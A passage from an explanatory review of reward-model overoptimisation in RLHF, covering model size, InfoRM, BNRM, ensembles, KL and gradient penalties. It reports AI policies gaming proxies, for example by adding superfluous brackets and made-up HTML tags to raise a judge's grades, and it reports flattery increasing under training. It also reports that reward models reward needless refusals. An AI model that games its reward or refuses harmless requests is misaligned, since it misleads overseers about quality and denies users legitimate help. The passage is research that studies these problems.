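Adding parameters to a large model also doesn't necessarily make its behaviour wilder. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing width on data with 15 per cent label noise. They found a pattern known as double descent: as width increased, error on new images fell, then rose to a peak when the networks were just large enough to fit all their training data, then fell again.

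Their explanation is that at the peak, effectively only one setting of the parameters fits every training example, including the errors, and fitting them all distorts the rest of the function. With many more parameters, many settings fit the data, and training tends to find a well-behaved one. The same effect appears in Sohl-Dickstein's fit of ten points, where the 10-parameter model did worst, and in the cubic from the four-reading example, whose four coefficients are the worst possible number for four readings.

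Extra parameters do not produce this benefit by themselves. Nakkiran and colleagues illustrated double descent with a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passes through every noisy point and still stays close to the true curve. A reader pointed out that the result depends on how the polynomial's components are scaled. Originally, a high-degree wiggle needed larger coefficients than a straight-line component of the same overall size. For degree 100, the sum of the squared coefficients was 67 times as large. Gradient descent, the fitting procedure, tends towards small coefficients, which biased the fit towards smooth components. When the reader rescaled the components to remove this bias, the large polynomial overfitted. Nakkiran and colleagues reran the example and agreed, but noted that the new curve was still fairly smooth apart from narrow spikes, and that its overfitting was much less harmful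 than that of a polynomial of degree 20.

The huge polynomial was therefore already regularised by a built-in bias towards small coefficients. A large reward model may be simpler in this sense than a small one.

It is unclear whether this explains the 2022 results. The proxies had between about 33 and 33,000 parameters per training comparison, so by that count alone they were all past the peak. But the peak's position also depends on whether training fits the data. A simpler explanation is that larger language models start with better representations of text, which give the reward model better features to score. Either way, the experiment compared large networks with small ones and did not simplify the reward learned by a network of a given size.

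### Five meanings of "simpler"

| Sense | How a designer could impose it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Train a smaller network | How intricate a scoring rule the network can represent |
| Size of weights | Charge for the squared weights, as in ridge regression | Heavy reliance on features with little data behind them |
| Number of features used | Remove features or set their weights to zero | Any reliance on the removed features |
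| Information retained | Compress each response into a short internal code before scoring it | Distinctions that the code leaves out |
| Smoothness | Penalise large differences in score between similar responses | Sudden jumps in score |

A proxy can be simple in one of these senses and not in another. The formula $y = (a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_{1000})\,x$ has a thousand parameters but can only produce straight lines. A rule that scores an answer 1 if it has more than 200 words and 0 otherwise uses one feature and retains one bit of information. But the rule is not smooth, since one extra word can change the score from 0 to 1, and it would be very easy to exploit.

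A larger network doesn't necessarily use more of the relevant features, either. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied reward models that score text about images but can take a shortcut by relying on the text alone. Models with 8 billion parameters were more accurate overall than those with 2 or 4 billion, but all three sizes did poorly on the hardest out-of-distribution tests. A training method meant to discourage the shortcut improved average out-of-distribution accuracy by 6.4 points at the smallest size and 10.4 at the largest.

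### Newer evidence on size

Later studies mostly agree that size helps, but less reliably than the 2022 curves suggest. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers, ranked by users' votes. On tests with answers that read well but contain errors or miss the question, loss fell steadily as model size and data increased. On tests of subjective taste, loss showed no trend. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some of these tests reward style, while larger models became more neutral about it.

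Comparisons between published reward models give less consistent results. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on pairs made up of a good answer and a version with one deliberate flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. Within the InternLM2 family, the 20-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher in 80 per cent of pairs, against 70 per cent for the 1.8-billion-parameter model. But a 3-billion-parameter model from another family reached 83 per cent, and on one type of surface mimicry the larger InternLM2 model reached only 79 per cent, against 96 for the smaller. *RM-R1* (2025) also notes that in two families, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters outscored those with 20 and 27 billion on standard benchmarks, although its own reward models, which write out their reasoning before judging, improved with size.

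All of these tests use fixed answers. Training can lead a policy to exploit flaws that the tests' designers never thought of, so experiments that optimise a policy against the reward model are better evidence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-$n$ part of the 2022 design with newer models. Their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and their gold model had 70 billion and came from a different family. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. At each proxy size, the highest gold score reached during optimisation grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits almost equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

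Their theory gives a reason for the slowness. Suppose that the quality of responses varies like independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses and provides no information about any others. The expected gain from using it is therefore no more than the expected quality of the best of $2M$ draws, which is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. Separately, a policy that stays within $K$ nats of its starting point can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The smaller bound applies, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. The theory leaves out generalisation from one response to similar ones, which is most of what makes a reward model useful, but its prediction matched the experiments well.

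Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write short stories instead of using best-of-$n$. Their proxies were language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that read two stories and judged which was better. A 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold model. Some judges answered directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. Across the runs, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points for policies trained by the direct judges and 116 for those trained by the reasoning judges. A lead of 136 points means winning about 69 per cent of comparisons. The gains generally continued even when the judge was larger than the policy, although the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a slightly better policy than the 14-billion-parameter one.

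Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With these algorithms, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one, a related finding that *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists among the known effects of size.

So there is little support for simply using a smaller network. But one of Raychev and colleagues' results favours a proxy that is simpler in the sense of being trained for less time. They saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The final version agreed with the gold model on 82.3 per cent of held-out pairs. An earlier version agreed on only 79.2 per cent, yet it trained the better policy. In this case it helped to stop training before the judge reached its best predictive accuracy, as the bolder reading of the LessWrong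 proposal implies.

That is a single comparison, and the gold model is a questionable proxy for human taste. In one of the study's other runs, 94 per cent of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. The gold model also scored policies trained with direct judges above those trained with reasoning judges in seven of eight matched settings, even though the direct judges were less accurate on held-out pairs. But the gold model was a direct judge from the same family. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and chose the story from the direct judges' policy 42 times, which is close to chance.

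## Do regularised reward models resist exploitation?

Designers can simplify a reward model without shrinking the network by restricting what its score may depend on. InfoRM limits how much information about a response reaches the score. The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) builds the score from a small number of factors. Both papers tested their reward models on fixed answers and also optimised policies against the models.

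### InfoRM's information bottleneck

Reward models tend to pick up features that accompany preferred answers in the training comparisons but are not what people wanted, such as length. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, try to filter these out with an information bottleneck, a short numerical code that has to carry everything the score will use. Training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

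where $X$ is the text, $S$ is the code and $Y$ is the human ranking. The mutual information $I(S;Y)$ is the amount by which the code reduces uncertainty about the ranking. For a choice between two responses it can be at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The other term is the information about the text that the code holds beyond what the ranking accounts for, and $\beta$ is the price of that information. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty.)

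Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so the method approximates them:

1. A language model reads a prompt and response and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 numbers.
2. The method draws each number at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The numbers drawn are the code.
3. A small network turns the code into a score.
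4. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \beta \sum_{x \in \{x_w,\, x_l\}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(S \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss for a preferred response $x_w$ and a rejected one $x_l$. The second penalises codes that differ from pure noise. For one number in the code with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the penalty before multiplying by $\beta$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2)$. A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has no penalty and carries no information about the response. A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 has a penalty of 3.8 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, including such a number for both responses adds 0.76 to the loss, which is more than the 0.69 by which a perfect prediction could reduce the loss compared with random guessing, so the code has to be coarse.

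The derivation in the longer journal version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), replaces the penalty on irrelevant information with an upper bound that penalises all information about the response. The method therefore has no separate test of relevance. It keeps a feature if the improvement in predicting the rankings outweighs the penalty for recording that feature.

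### What the bottleneck changed

Miao and colleagues trained standard and InfoRM reward models from four language models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard model's figure first. The two Anthropic columns are in-distribution and the other two out-of-distribution.

| Base model | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
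|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 73.62 → 73.72 | 72.26 → 72.65 | 64.90 → 68.70 | 62.10 → 63.30 |
| Llama3-8B | 73.36 → 73.57 | 70.31 → 72.75 | 68.93 → 71.17 | 61.07 → 61.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.70 → 73.60 | 73.60 → 73.40 | 70.00 → 72.10 | 61.80 → 62.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.70 → 74.40 | 73.60 → 73.20 | 77.30 → 78.50 | 65.60 → 66.20 |

InfoRM scored higher in all 16 out-of-distribution comparisons, including those on two further benchmarks, by 2.0 points on average. Seven of the eight in-distribution changes were smaller than half a point. With Mistral and Qwen, InfoRM was slightly less accurate on held-out data from the training source and more accurate elsewhere. The LessWrong proposal, on its bolder reading, recommends this trade-off, but the losses are small enough to be due to chance. The gains on RM-Bench are also small, although that benchmark was built to expose reward models that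 are misled by style.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, a second team, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), compared InfoRM with its own method. They trained InfoRM on 40,000 comparisons from a different collection. With Gemma 2 2B as the base model, held-out accuracy fell from 74.5 to 73.9 per cent, while RewardBench accuracy rose from 75.7 to 79.2 per cent. Both accuracies rose with the older Gemma 2B.

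To test InfoRM under optimisation, Miao and colleagues (2024) repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues (2022). The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxies had up to 1.4 billion. The gold model had 7 billion and came from a different family, which removes one doubt about the earlier design. They also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped. With a standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, and the flipped labels made the fall worse. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout training, with or without the flipped labels.

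The journal version uses GPT-4 as the judge instead of a gold model. On helpfulness prompts with Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy in 58.5 per cent of comparisons and the standard policy in 13.9 per cent, with ties in the rest. The standard policy was a weak baseline because it had no KL penalty. When Miao and colleagues added one, InfoRM still won on helpfulness, by 62 per cent to 15 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B. But on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, InfoRM lost with two of the four base models, by 38 per cent to 30 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B and by 27 per cent to 25 per cent with Llama3-8B. It also lost with the same two models on a second set of safety prompts.

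The paper reports that some hacking remained on harmlessness prompts, and it adds a penalty on the policy to address this. The optimiser therefore still needed to be constrained even with a regularised proxy, at least on prompts where a reward model can easily overvalue refusals.

With Llama2-7B as the base, policies trained against InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than policies trained against the standard reward model. GPT-4 judged the shorter answers better, so much of the missing text was probably padding. Miao and colleagues also report fewer refusals of harmless requests with InfoRM.

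### Scores built from non-negative factors

A standard reward model multiplies the features in its last layer by weights and adds up the results. BNRM keeps this structure but allows no negative numbers. For each response, the language model's features determine a probability distribution over the strength of each of 1,024 factors. The method draws the strengths $\theta_k$ from these distributions, and draws one set of weights $\Phi_k$ that applies to every response. The score is

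$$r = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k$$

For example, an answer with strength 0.9 on a factor for clear explanation (weight 0.5), strength 0.4 on a factor for numbered steps (weight 0.1), and zero on everything else scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.49. Training minimises the usual comparison loss plus $\eta$ times the KL divergence between these distributions and priors that favour values near zero. This is meant to ensure that each response activates few factors, and that factors which do not help across the whole dataset get almost no weight.

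No factor can lower a score, so the model can penalise invented quotations only by giving points to answers that lack them.

Duan and colleagues trained BNRM on Unified-Feedback, a mixed collection of preference comparisons. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 comparisons, BNRM scored 74.2 per cent on held-out comparisons, against 68.8 for a standard reward model, and 72.5 per cent on RewardBench, against 64.5. This is regularisation in the textbook sense, since it improves prediction on held-out data. With 400,000 comparisons, the gain on RewardBench shrank from 8.0 points to 5.0, as one would expect, because a prior has less influence when there is more data.

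BNRM's most striking results come from training on scarce or mislabelled data. Trained on 1,000 comparisons, it matched the RewardBench accuracy of a standard model trained on 20,000. When the researchers flipped 40 per cent of the labels at random, BNRM outperformed the standard model by up to 16.7 per cent and did about as well as a standard model trained with 10 to 20 per cent flipped.

Differences in learning rate complicate these comparisons. The paper's settings give BNRM a learning rate five times that of the baselines. Under those settings, 1,000 training comparisons amount to about 83 updates, after which a standard model with a low learning rate may hardly have moved from its starting point. Some of BNRM's advantage with little data could therefore come from faster training. When the researchers retrained a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model on cleaner data, BNRM raised its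 RewardBench score only from 93.1 to 93.6, with a learning rate ten times that of the baseline.

### Less sensitive to length, but still usually wrong

The hard part of RM-Bench pairs a good answer with a worse one that is longer and better formatted. On these answers, the correlation between length and score was 0.488 for the standard reward model and 0.123 for BNRM, although BNRM's training does not explicitly account for length.

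This is good evidence that BNRM reduces length bias. But it raised accuracy on the same pairs only from 33.6 per cent to about 36, where guessing would give 50. On the easy pairs, accuracy rose by 6.5 points. The correlation between reward and length can fall a long way while the model still rewards other surface features, such as formatting.

The factors partly show what the model rewards. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to describe some of the factors with the largest weights. One of them, factor 343, responds to mishandled safety questions, and the answer that activated it most was a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. All the factors have positive weights, so a needless refusal like this earns a little extra reward. This is plausibly because the same stock phrase is often the right answer to a dangerous question, which would make it a useful predictor in the training data. A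 standard reward model could have the same fault, but the fault would be harder to find.

### What happened to the policies

Duan and colleagues also used BNRM for best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 405 responses. A gold model's scores stayed in line with BNRM's, but showed hacking when they used the standard proxy instead. The gold model's name indicates it was also trained on Unified-Feedback, so this test could not reveal biases that run through the whole collection.

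They then used reinforcement learning to train two 8-billion-parameter language models and scored the results on eight benchmarks. The paper reports that average accuracy rose from 62.83 to 74.98 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 55.68 to 62.25 per cent for OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT. The averages after training are correct, but the individual scores before training average 67.51 and 62.08. The gains are therefore 7.5 points instead of 12.2 for the first model, and 0.2 points instead of 6.6 for the second.

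| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Average before training, as printed | 62.83 | 55.68 |
| Average before training, recomputed | 67.51 | 62.08 |
| Average after training with BNRM | 74.98 | 62.25 |
| Largest gain | TriviaQA, +39.35 | IFEval, +7.49 |
| Tasks that got worse | HellaSwag −2.55, MMLU −1.59, GSM8K −1.44 | HellaSwag −11.83, BBH −5.49, RACE −3.53 |

The printed averages for the five rival reward models are too low as well. After correction, four of the five did better than BNRM on the second language model. On the first, BNRM still has a clear lead, but nearly all of its gain comes from two benchmarks, RACE (reading comprehension) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). The average gain on the other six is 0.6 points. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 32.64 to 71.99 per cent. Training on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the model that many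 facts, so it probably changed how the model presents its answers.

These benchmarks mostly measure skills, and a policy can keep its skills while flattering users or padding its answers. Human judgement is closer to the true objective. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and on average preferred the BNRM-trained policy in 51 per cent and the original Llama model in 31 per cent. This is encouraging, but the Llama model had received no further training. Isolating the effect of regularisation would require comparing the BNRM-trained policy with one trained in the same way against a standard reward model.

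### Raising the penalty

If simplifying a proxy involves a trade-off, performance should first improve and then decline as the penalty grows. Both papers test this in an appendix.

Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM with Llama2-7B on helpfulness prompts, varying $\beta$, which controls the strength of compression. The policy's win rate was highest at $\beta = 0.1$. At smaller values, their outlier measure of hacking rose sharply late in training, which they attribute to irrelevant information getting through. At 0.1 and above, the signs of hacking disappeared. They recommend 0.1 because more compression could also remove useful information.

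Duan and colleagues varied BNRM's $\eta$ using Gemma 2B and 40,000 comparisons. Average accuracy was highest at $\eta = 10^{-5}$ and lower at both extremes, but the differences were moderate. Even the weakest setting, $\eta = 10^{-6}$, reached 72.7 per cent on RewardBench, slightly above the 72.5 reported in the main results for the recommended value and far above the standard model's 64.5.

A penalty ten times weaker kept the whole gain on that benchmark, so most of BNRM's advantage there must come from something other than the strength of the penalty. It could come from the non-negative factors, the random sampling or the higher learning rate, but the paper does not separate their effects.

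An intermediate penalty worked best in both sweeps, but only the InfoRM sweep tracked a policy during training. That sweep covers one base model and one set of prompts, and its measure of hacking depends on InfoRM's own latent code, which changes with $\beta$.

### Ensembles and other ways to regularise

An ensemble trains several reward models and combines their scores. The designer can take the average, take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. An error peculiar to one model then has less influence. If each model's error has variance $v$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average of $n$ models has variance

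$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five models reduce the variance to $0.6v$, and no number of models can reduce it below $0.5v$.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs and not just separate fine-tuning runs. Separate pretraining presumably makes their errors less alike. Some kinds of reward hacking still persisted because every member made similar mistakes.

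Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, if errors are unbiased, optimising against an ensemble gets closer to optimising the true objective as the ensemble grows. If the members share errors, hacking persists. Their analysis also shows how strongly optimisation magnifies the remaining error. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty's coefficient, then rescales. With a coefficient of 0.5, a response that the proxy overrates by 1 becomes 7.4 times as probable as it should be, relative to an equally good response that is scored accurately. With a coefficient of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

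WARM averages the parameters of several reward models into one, so only one model has to be run. In GPT-4 comparisons by Miao and colleagues, policies trained with InfoRM beat those trained with ensembles and with WARM. On helpfulness prompts with Mistral-7B, for example, InfoRM won by 40 to 20 against the average of an ensemble and by 60 to 15 against WARM.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduces another method, GRM. It trains the network to keep modelling text while it learns to score responses, so that fitting the comparisons does less damage to the features learned in pretraining. Both GRM, which preserves information, and InfoRM, which discards it, can help, and in both methods the comparisons alone no longer determine the features.

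Duan and colleagues tested most of these methods on the same 40,000 comparisons. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Label smoothing, a simpler regulariser, penalises overconfident predictions.

| Reward model | Held-out, Gemma 2B | RewardBench, Gemma 2B | Held-out, Gemma 2 2B | RewardBench, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8 | 64.5 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 61.1 | 74.7 | 76.6 |
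| Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 65.2 | 75.1 | 77.8 |
| GRM (three variants) | 70.2–71.5 | 66.6–70.8 | 75.2–75.8 | 77.3–77.6 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 71.2 | 73.9 | 79.2 |
| BNRM | 74.2 | 72.5 | 77.2 | 79.7 |

The choice of regulariser matters more than whether one is used. On RewardBench, label smoothing gave the smallest gain of any method with one base model and lowered the score by 3.4 points with the other, while InfoRM and BNRM raised the score with both.

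A different response is to make the reward model more complicated. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the training data. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's internal features into the reward model and updates the reward model's scoring layers throughout training. It raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 points, or by 2.9 to 6.1 after a correction for length. But R2M collects no new human judgements. It treats the response with the highest current score as preferred and the lowest as rejected, so a bias that determines which responses score highest and lowest will also shape the next update.

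### Random errors and shared errors

In these experiments, regularisation has worked best against random errors in the labels. Suppose people prefer the better of two answers 80 per cent of the time, and someone then flips 40 per cent of the labels at random. The better answer still wins $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56$ per cent of the time, but detecting that preference takes roughly 25 times as many comparisons, because the margin over 50 per cent is a fifth as large. A regulariser that stops the model from fitting individual flipped labels makes better use of the comparisons available.

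Suppose the labellers choose the longer answer 60 per cent of the time even when it is worse. This is misspecification, so more data would not help. Averaging an ensemble would not help either, since all its members learn from the same labels. A model that corrected the mistake would even score worse on held-out comparisons from the same labellers.

Length can be a spurious feature in either of these ways. If long answers happen to be better in a small sample, a regulariser can reduce the model's reliance on length, so that its scores depend more on content. If the labellers themselves favour long answers, length is a real predictor of the labels, and a rough word count takes up little of InfoRM's latent code. As $\beta$ rises, the bottleneck might therefore discard subtle signs of quality before length. InfoRM's policies gave shorter answers, which suggests that this did not happen with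 Anthropic's comparisons, but it might still happen with data that has a stronger bias towards long answers.

Designers who know about a bias can correct for it directly. ODIN, which Miao and colleagues describe among earlier remedies, gives the reward model two outputs and trains them to separate length from the rest of what people prefer. The designer is adding knowledge that the labels don't contain, much like choosing a separate ridge penalty for one feature. Duan and colleagues object that corrections for a specific bias usually generalise poorly to others. A reward model corrected for length can still overvalue bullet points, confident phrasing or flattery, and the designer has to notice each of these to correct it.

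## Does it help to restrain the optimiser instead?

Most developers who use RLHF rely on a KL penalty instead of correcting the reward model's biases one by one. They leave its scores as they are and maximise $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ to keep the policy near its starting point, where the reward model is most likely to be accurate.

In classic RLHF, as Lambert describes it, developers subtract the penalty from the reward. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), they usually add it to the training loss instead. GRPO is a newer algorithm that generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

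### What β does

The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales, as in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' analysis of ensembles. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this rule from the fact that, at the maximum, $\hat r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ is the same for every response $y$. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a response with a lower value to one with a higher value would raise the objective.

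Suppose the starting model gives a particular nonsensical answer once in a million tries, and the reward model scores it 5 points above all other answers, which score the same. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy under the penalty gives the nonsensical answer 0.015 per cent of the time. This rises to 2.2 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$ and 95 per cent with $\beta = 0.3$. A fairly small change in $\beta$ can therefore turn a policy that almost never hacks the reward into one that nearly always does.

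The penalty would suppress an excellent answer just as strongly if it started out equally rare. It also gives little protection against faults that are already common. Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 20 per cent of its answers, and the reward model scores flattering answers 1 point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share of flattering answers rises to 65 per cent. The policy moves only about 0.5 nats from the starting model, compared with 13 nats for the nonsensical answer at $\beta = 0.3$.

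### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty in their 2022 gold-model experiments, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. They trained policies with penalties of different strengths and compared them at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. The penalised policies had higher proxy scores, but their gold scores were no better. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a stronger penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early.

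The extra proxy score was therefore entirely an overestimate. One plausible reason is that the penalty encourages the policy to get as much proxy score as it can from each nat of divergence, and exploiting the proxy's errors is one way to do that. Because the penalty always widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, Gao and colleagues set it to zero in the rest of their experiments. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter chooses before training.

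The algorithm they used, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also restrained the policy. It limits how far each update can take the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows its drift from the starting point. This restraint seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

They also cautioned against treating KL divergence as a general measure of optimisation. Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A policy that merely swapped words for synonyms could diverge greatly from the starting policy without changing the proxy or gold score. A targeted change, like the increase in flattery above, can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Distance from the starting policy is therefore only a rough guide to where the reward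 model is wrong.

### Why sharp peaks in the reward are suspicious

Another way to restrain the optimiser is to steer it towards regions where the proxy is likely to be accurate, even if they are far from the starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this by penalising large gradients.

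Suppose adding a stray bracket to an answer changes its true quality by at most 0.1 but raises its proxy score by 3. The proxy then overstates the difference by at least 2.9, so at least one of the two proxy scores is wrong, even if we can't tell which. If good answers generally stay good under small changes, a sharp peak in the proxy is a sign of error.

Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a bound. They assume that two responses a distance $\delta$ apart can differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$, for some constant $L$. Let $P$ be the probability that two responses drawn from the policy are within $\delta$ of each other but differ by more than $K$ on the proxy, where $K$ is larger than $L\delta$. Then, on comparisons between the policy's own responses, the proxy's loss exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

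$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\, P$$

If one pair in ten is like the pair with the stray bracket, the excess is at least 0.037. This is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from random guessing, but it is a lower bound and counts only errors of this kind.

The method does not search for such pairs. It maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $J(\phi)$ is the average proxy reward of a policy with weights $\phi$. The gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how steeply that reward changes as the weights change, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, sharp or flat. But training relies on random samples of responses, so the weights keep wandering around the top. If the reward near a peak is $-\tfrac{a}{2}x^2$ and the weights are typically 0.1 away from it, the squared gradient is 0.01 for a flat peak with $a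 = 1$ and 100 for a sharp one with $a = 100$. The penalty is therefore 10,000 times larger near the sharp peak.

To apply the penalty, the method computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two gradients. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so each training step took only about 1 per cent longer.

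The gradient penalty regularises the optimiser. It makes the policy less likely to settle on the proxy's sharp peaks, but the peaks remain because the reward model's scores do not change. A designer could instead smooth the reward model itself. The idea behind the penalty comes from work on overfitting, where researchers have long connected flat minima of the training loss with better performance on new data.

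The argument has two gaps when applied to language models. Its proofs assume a policy that adds normally distributed noise to a continuous action, such as the angle of a robot's arm. Text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance. The assumption about true reward is doubtful in arithmetic, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning instead of wording, but they acknowledge that the true reward on reasoning tasks might still change abruptly.

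They also acknowledge that the penalty may favour maxima that are flat but wrong, in which case it could even cause reward hacking and a low gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this happen and know of no proxy with such maxima. The user votes behind GPT-4o's flattery may be an example, though. A reward model fitted to those votes would probably give high scores to many differently worded flattering answers, forming a broad plateau with no sharp peak for the penalty to avoid.

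### Results on instructions and arithmetic

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with no penalty, with a KL penalty, and with the gradient penalty alone, tuning the strength of each penalty separately. For AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, the proxy was an ordinary reward model, and the table gives the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to reference answers. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the table gives the percentage answered correctly.

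| Task and proxy | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
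| GSM8K, fixed rules | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The gradient penalty did best in every row. On AlpacaFarm, the KL penalty also did better than no penalty at each of the three sizes, by 8.6 points at the largest. All the AlpacaFarm runs used early stopping, so the KL penalty added a benefit that early stopping alone did not provide. This conflicts with the 2022 result, but the two experiments used different models, algorithms and settings, and Gao and colleagues had warned that settings might matter.

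The AlpacaFarm runs cannot show whether either penalty helps with misspecification, because OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the comparisons for the reward model and judged the final answers. Any bias it has therefore counts as part of the true objective. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three different starting policies and reward models. The gradient penalty had a clear advantage when the reward model was weak, which is when proxy error matters most.

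In the GSM8K runs with a judge, another Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters graded each response from 1 to 5 with access to the correct answer. Even so, policies trained without a penalty learned to raise their grades with superfluous brackets and made-up HTML tags. The larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5 per cent to 1.9, far below where it started, as Sohl-Dickstein's strong version of Goodhart's law predicts. Only the smaller policy's GSM8K results come from three runs each, so the exact size of the larger policy's drop is uncertain. But the smaller policy's accuracy also fell after an early peak, while the judge's grades kept rising.

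Replacing the judge with fixed rules that check whether the final answer is correct helped more than any penalty. With these rules and no penalty, the two policies reached 52.1 and 72.9 per cent, compared with 41.0 and 67.8 for the best runs with a judge. Restraining the optimiser recovered much, but not all, of the performance lost to the poor proxy.

With fixed rules, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by about 8 points and barely changed the larger one's. This makes sense if the penalty helps by avoiding proxy error. A mechanical check of the final answer contains little such error, so holding the policy near its starting point mostly prevents it from learning. The smaller policy started with 3 per cent of answers correct, so it had a lot to learn.

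### Too much attention to formatting

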